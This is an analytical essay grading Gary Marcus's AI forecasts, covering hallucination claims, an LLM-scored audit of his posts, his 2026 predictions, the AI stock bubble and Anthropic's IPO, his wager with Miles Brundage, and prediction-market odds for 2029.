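Marcus didn't say how rare hallucinations would have to become before they stopped counting as a continuing problem. A chatbot that gave a billion answers a day and made something up in one of every ten thousand would be far more reliable than anything available in 2025, but it would still produce 100,000 hallucinations a day, so a critic could publish a new example every day. After the o3 demonstration, Marcus complained that other people don't give "lines in the sand in advance" about AGI. His own predictions about hallucinations, reasoning and reliability don't set such lines either.

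In 2022, Scott Alexander declined a bet that Marcus had offered him. Marcus bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander explained on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he also expected them to succeed. He disagreed with Marcus about the trend, and saw no reason why later models should not keep improving until they could answer every such question. He wrote that Marcus couldn't point to any specific kind of reasoning problem that such models would never solve.

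Alexander also asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used, and the child got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but his point was that silly mistakes don't prove that a mind lacks some essential part. He then turned the dispute into a testable prediction, giving a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, for instance by beating a ten-year-old at them.

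Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended the argument in 2025. He wrote that GPT-3 could solve most of the problems in Marcus's January 2020 list, and that GPT-4 could solve most of the fifteen in his next list. Marcus had since published new examples of ChatGPT's mistakes, such as leaving states out of a table of all the US states, but he had used the free version. Todd gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month, and it listed all fifty states and handled follow-up questions about population density and the number of vowels in each name. He tried only a few prompts, and he conceded that the tables probably still contained some errors and that agents weren't yet working well.

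Marcus still answers that language models have the same underlying problem, which he thinks is the lack of a proper model of the world. In spring 2025 he quoted a study that found language models fell "significantly short" of solving Olympiad-level mathematics problems. In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That was an enormous improvement in a few months, but "reasoning flubs will continue" was still true in December because the models made mistakes elsewhere. A prediction that stays true through such a large change is little help in judging how fast AI is improving.

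### Two thousand claims, graded by machine

Dave Goldblatt did a much broader audit in March 2026. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, he reported extracting 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. He used Claude and ChatGPT to score the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and concluded that Marcus was more right than wrong on those the evidence could settle.

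Marcus did best on specific technical weaknesses, such as security vulnerabilities, and much worse on the economics. In the discussion on Frontpage, Goldblatt said that 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations were supported, while 41% of 63 claims about a bubble were contradicted. The remaining claims in each group included some with mixed evidence or no result yet. He also said that the evidence against Marcus was strongest on the claims that deep learning is hitting a wall, and that Marcus made such claims more often even as the contradictions accumulated.

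Several commenters objected because no human had checked Claude's verdicts. One asked why Claude had accepted a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and could cause deaths. Goldblatt thought there was good evidence for the claim, including investigations by the US road-safety agency, but admitted that the dataset recorded no reasons or sources for any of the verdicts. He agreed that without them the dataset was "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

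He defended the broad pattern by pointing out that the two systems agreed on the main groups of claims, including security and the bubble, although they differed on individual cases. ChatGPT had worked separately, comparing 164 themes with AI companies' own documentation. Their agreement is some reassurance, but two language models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake. Goldblatt accepted that using language models to judge claims about language models was somewhat circular. He said he had no clean answer except that the data was public and anyone could check it. One critic replied that he was asking other people to do the work he had skipped.

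The audit also counts every claim equally, and many of them are not forecasts. One commenter found that the supported claims included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which counts as much as a prediction that the industry will collapse. When Luu audited Ed Zitron, he excluded claims that were bound to come true. Another commenter suggested grading chains of claims together, so that a true statement would get less credit when Marcus used it to support a false one. When a third said that the overall percentage was the wrong thing to look at, Goldblatt agreed and called the percentage "a distraction".

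## Predictions still open: the 2026 list and the wager with Miles Brundage

Marcus published his predictions for 2026 in the same post as his grade of sixteen out of seventeen. The new list was much shorter than the previous one and had no confidence tiers.

| Prediction | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Almost certainly right for 2026, open for 2027 |
| Humanoid home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Probably right |
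| No country will be decisively ahead in AI | Depends on wording |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate | Probably right, but hard to get wrong |
| People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble | Doubtful |
| A backlash will make AI an issue in the midterm elections | Open |
| This list will do less well than the last one | Depends on the other six |

Some people still publicly disagree with the first prediction, though Marcus doubted that many would. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. "Minimal" AGI is presumably a lower bar than Marcus's, but the 2027 half of his prediction is bolder than he thought, and he will deserve real credit if it holds.

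In the summer of 2026, Marcus asked Rodney Brooks about Elon Musk's plans for a billion humanoid robots. According to Marcus, who reported the exchange in September, Brooks said no humanoid in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a human. That fits Marcus's prediction about robots, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Marcus had cited Brooks when making the prediction. Brooks's answer is also about how useful the robots are, and a company could sell many that aren't very useful.

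Whether the prediction about countries holds depends on what counts as a decisive lead. The strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are a few months behind. Marcus can reasonably say that gap is not decisive, but someone who thinks AI will soon speed up its own development could say that it is.

Marcus predicted that work would "escalate" on neurosymbolic AI and on world models, which are systems with an internal picture of how things behave. That could mean more papers, more money or better products, and at least one of these seems almost certain to happen in any year.

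Judging the midterm prediction requires evidence about voters. Marcus has written of a "Blue Wave" in November, but Democratic gains don't show that AI as an issue won anyone's vote. He also wrote that Donald Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, which no event can refute. Trump's statements in November put little distance between him and AI. He said "I don't mind guardrails" early in the month, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, but told foreign leaders on 19 November that his government opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

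Marcus's seventh prediction was that he would do worse than in 2025, when his grade was 94%. He gave an encouraging reason, that the field had become more open-minded and therefore harder to predict. Because of this prediction, he gets the same score whether all six of the others come true or one fails. If all six come true, he has beaten his 2025 grade, so the seventh is wrong and he gets six out of seven. If one fails, he has 83% on those six, so the seventh is right and he again gets six out of seven.

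### The bubble

Marcus predicted that 2025 would be known as "the year of the peak bubble" and as when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. He wrote that valuations might rise before they fell, but that the craze for shares in the software company Oracle in September 2025, and what followed, would in hindsight look like the beginning of the end. In January 2026 he contributed a more dramatic version to a Politico Magazine list of fifteen possible "black swan events". Such events are surprises almost by definition, so his entry was more a warning than a forecast. Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* summarises it as the bubble bursting and the public turning against AI.

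Valuations did go up, but many fell in November 2026. Marcus (2026) reported that the markets had lost $2.5 trillion on 5 November. Eight days later, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) listed six-month falls of 29% for Nvidia, 35% for Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. To him this looked like "a bubble popping". He also admitted that high valuations had lasted "a lot longer than I expected", much as he had already admitted being wrong about investors in 2024.

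That admission is hard to reconcile with the prediction. If the party went on until November 2026, people would seem to have little reason to remember 2025 as its peak. The percentages don't support the prediction either, because they measure the fall from May 2026, and a share that has lost 29% since then could still be worth more than it ever was in 2025.

Marcus has argued since August 2023 that generative AI would disappoint financially because companies using similar methods would compete away their profits. But he attributed November's fall to the election and to what he calls the Huang Affair, which led to a change of leadership at Nvidia. "None of this was on my bingo card," he wrote of the affair. He says Nvidia had been financing many of its own customers, so the industry was fragile and anything might have triggered the fall. He also says he could never tell when investors would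 notice that the economics made no sense. That is a fair position, but it means he can't get a date from his economic argument, and he has repeatedly got the date wrong.

On 13 November Marcus wrote that Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public, and would now count itself lucky to get $1.5 trillion. It went public six days later at $83 a share, in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The offer price therefore implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (1.75 / 1.17), the figure Marcus had named.

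Within a week the shares had dropped below the offer price (Fortune, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*). By 4 December they were about 45% above it (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). Unless the number of shares has changed much, the company is now worth about $1.5 trillion × 1.45, or $2.2 trillion, which is more than it had hoped for before the fall. A price that moves this much in two weeks could easily fall again. But investors who had begun to lose confidence in generative AI in 2025 would hardly have paid about $81 billion for new Anthropic shares a year later.

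Marcus has better evidence for his claim that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributes partly to subsidies from Musk. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But the prediction was about shares, which can rise for years while a company loses money.

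Two other forecasters, Remmelt and Marcus (no relation to Gary), bet on the same question using criteria a judge could apply. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as meeting at least two of three written criteria by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash and receives $25,000 if there is one, so the bet is worthwhile for him if the probability of a crash is above 5/30, or 16.67%. During 2026, his opponent concluded from companies' revenues that he had already won and asked Remmelt to pay.

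Even written criteria can miss the event they are meant to identify. Remmelt thought the most plausible crash was one in which investment collapsed while subscription revenues mostly held up, and a test based on revenue would not detect such a crash.

### The wager

Marcus has been trying to bet on AGI since 2022, when Elon Musk said he expected it by 2029. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* offered Musk a $100,000 bet and proposed five tasks to decide it. A few days later, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) raised the offer. Musk didn't accept, and Marcus says Musk has since ignored two offers to bet a million dollars.

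Miles Brundage did accept a bet. He is an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, and he expects rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks, here in shortened form:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
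2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in The New York Times, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a non-expert user.
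7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow "little or no human involvement". Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

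Brundage wins if AI can perform eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Even if AI can do the other seven, he needs at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. A reader commented that these three verged on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got "a good deal".

A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will settle the wager. They can consult anyone and take months to decide. They are supposed to determine whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for which the post suggests a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

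This is a much better forecast than anything on the yearly lists. It has a date, a threshold and outside judges, and the stakes even give a rough probability. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Let p be the probability that AI manages eight tasks. Brundage breaks even when

p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000

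which gives p = 20,000 / 22,000 = 10/11, or about 91%. Below that, he should expect to lose.

Readers can infer far less about Marcus's confidence from the stakes. By the same arithmetic, he would expect to profit if he thought the chance of AI falling short was above 1/11, or about 9%, so he could have been 10% sure or 99% sure. The two men later added a note saying the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

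Even for Brundage, 91% is only a rough guide. Both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result determines only who picks the charities. If Brundage thinks Marcus would choose a good charity, he doesn't lose much by being wrong.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. At those probabilities, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000. The forecast is nearly two years old, though, and AI has changed a lot since then.

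### How many tasks has AI solved?

Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in 2025. In September 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, still saw a 28% chance that an AI would do so. Taylor marked Marcus correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of many people's forecasts. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four of the tasks.

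In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks solved still looked to be "approximately zero". How accurate this is depends heavily on the exact wording of the tasks.

The proof task asks for "arbitrary" proofs, but a footnote makes it easier by limiting them to theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or that take a limited amount of extra reading to reach. The task is still demanding, because the system has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 90% of papers has about a 12% chance of passing (0.9²⁰). For an even chance, it would need a success rate of nearly 97%.

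On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Manifold traders had given an AI a 2% chance of proving it by the end of 2025. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

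An AI that can do this can write formal mathematics on an enormous scale, which is the difficult part of the proof task. The wager differs somewhat, because it starts from proofs that people have written in ordinary language and requires 20 of them from different areas. But the judges are supposed to consider what is feasible, and they could run the test themselves. Marcus made his statement eleven weeks before the proof came out, and by December "approximately zero" had become hard to defend for this task.

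The same proof could be a candidate for the Nobel-calibre task. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery and whether this one was produced with little human involvement. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Marcus has a stronger case on the coding task. Length is no longer much of an obstacle, but the code has to be "bug-free", the system has to achieve this "reliably", and gluing together existing libraries doesn't count. Few human programmers could promise 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls the bug-free requirement silly and untestable, and replaces it with no more bugs than a human's version would have. AI has a much better chance of meeting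 that standard than the wager's, under which one serious bug might be enough to fail.

Several other tasks have similar wording. A legal brief must not contain a single invented case, and a film summary must not make anything up. Marcus can call such a task unsolved because of one failure, while Brundage can cite a long run of successes as evidence that it is solved. The prediction that "hallucinations will continue" has a similar problem, but here someone other than Marcus will choose between the two readings.

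Brundage is still not close to winning. If AI had completed two or three of the tasks by September, Marcus's count was wrong, but AI still had to complete at least five more in sixteen months.

### Predictions for 2029

Marcus has made two sets of predictions about 2029. The first comes from a bet he proposed to Musk in 2022. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to understand a film, understand a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, or convert arbitrary proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI could do at least three of these five tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do them.

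Forecasters expect Marcus to lose on most of these. Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* stood at 96% in April 2025, and the market on code stood at 80% that July. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* stood at 83% some time before November 2025, at least a year before the Riemann proof. Success on those three tasks alone would have won Musk the bet. In January 2025 Metaculus gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. So Metaculus forecasters thought Marcus would probably beat Brundage but would almost certainly have lost to Musk. The difference is largely because the bet with Brundage includes prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries.

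The markets' criteria are easier to meet than Marcus's, though. The market on proofs requires success on only 75% of the mathematics papers posted to a large preprint site in 2029. A system with exactly that success rate would have about a 0.3% chance of getting 20 out of 20 in the wager's test.

The second set has nine predictions, which Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists with the chance that each will come true:

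| Prediction for 2029 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China and the US basically tied on language models | 17% | 22% |
| Pure language models still hallucinate | 88% | 67% |
| Pure language models still make stupid errors | 48% | 50% |
| Slim profit margins for language models | 37% | 50% |
| Human experts still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs | 81% | 76% |
| Some occupations of 2025 no longer exist | 87% | 90% |
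| Driverless taxis common, but in under half of major cities | 72% | 59% |
| Specialised models still beat general chatbots in many domains | 90% | 87% |
| Humanoid home robots over five feet tall still only demos | 36% | 32% |

The March prices add up to an expected 5.3 correct predictions out of nine. Few people had traded in this market, so the individual prices are weak evidence. The fall from 88% to 67% for the hallucination prediction is still striking, because Marcus has made that prediction more consistently than any other.

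The market's creator called Marcus's grading of his 2024 list "somewhat debatable" and did not want to let people score their own predictions. The alternatives also looked flawed, because traders voting on the result would have at least play money at stake, and a language model would be judging whether language models still hallucinate. The creator settled on "general consensus of some sort" and decided not to bet.

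In July 2026 Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, praised Marcus for making falsifiable predictions but said they were not very good. The 2022 set fits that description, since anyone can give an AI a new novel and ask it questions, and the answers will probably count against Marcus. He is likely to do better with the nine later predictions, but they are harder to falsify because he didn't say how slim a profit margin has to be or how many stupid errors are too many.
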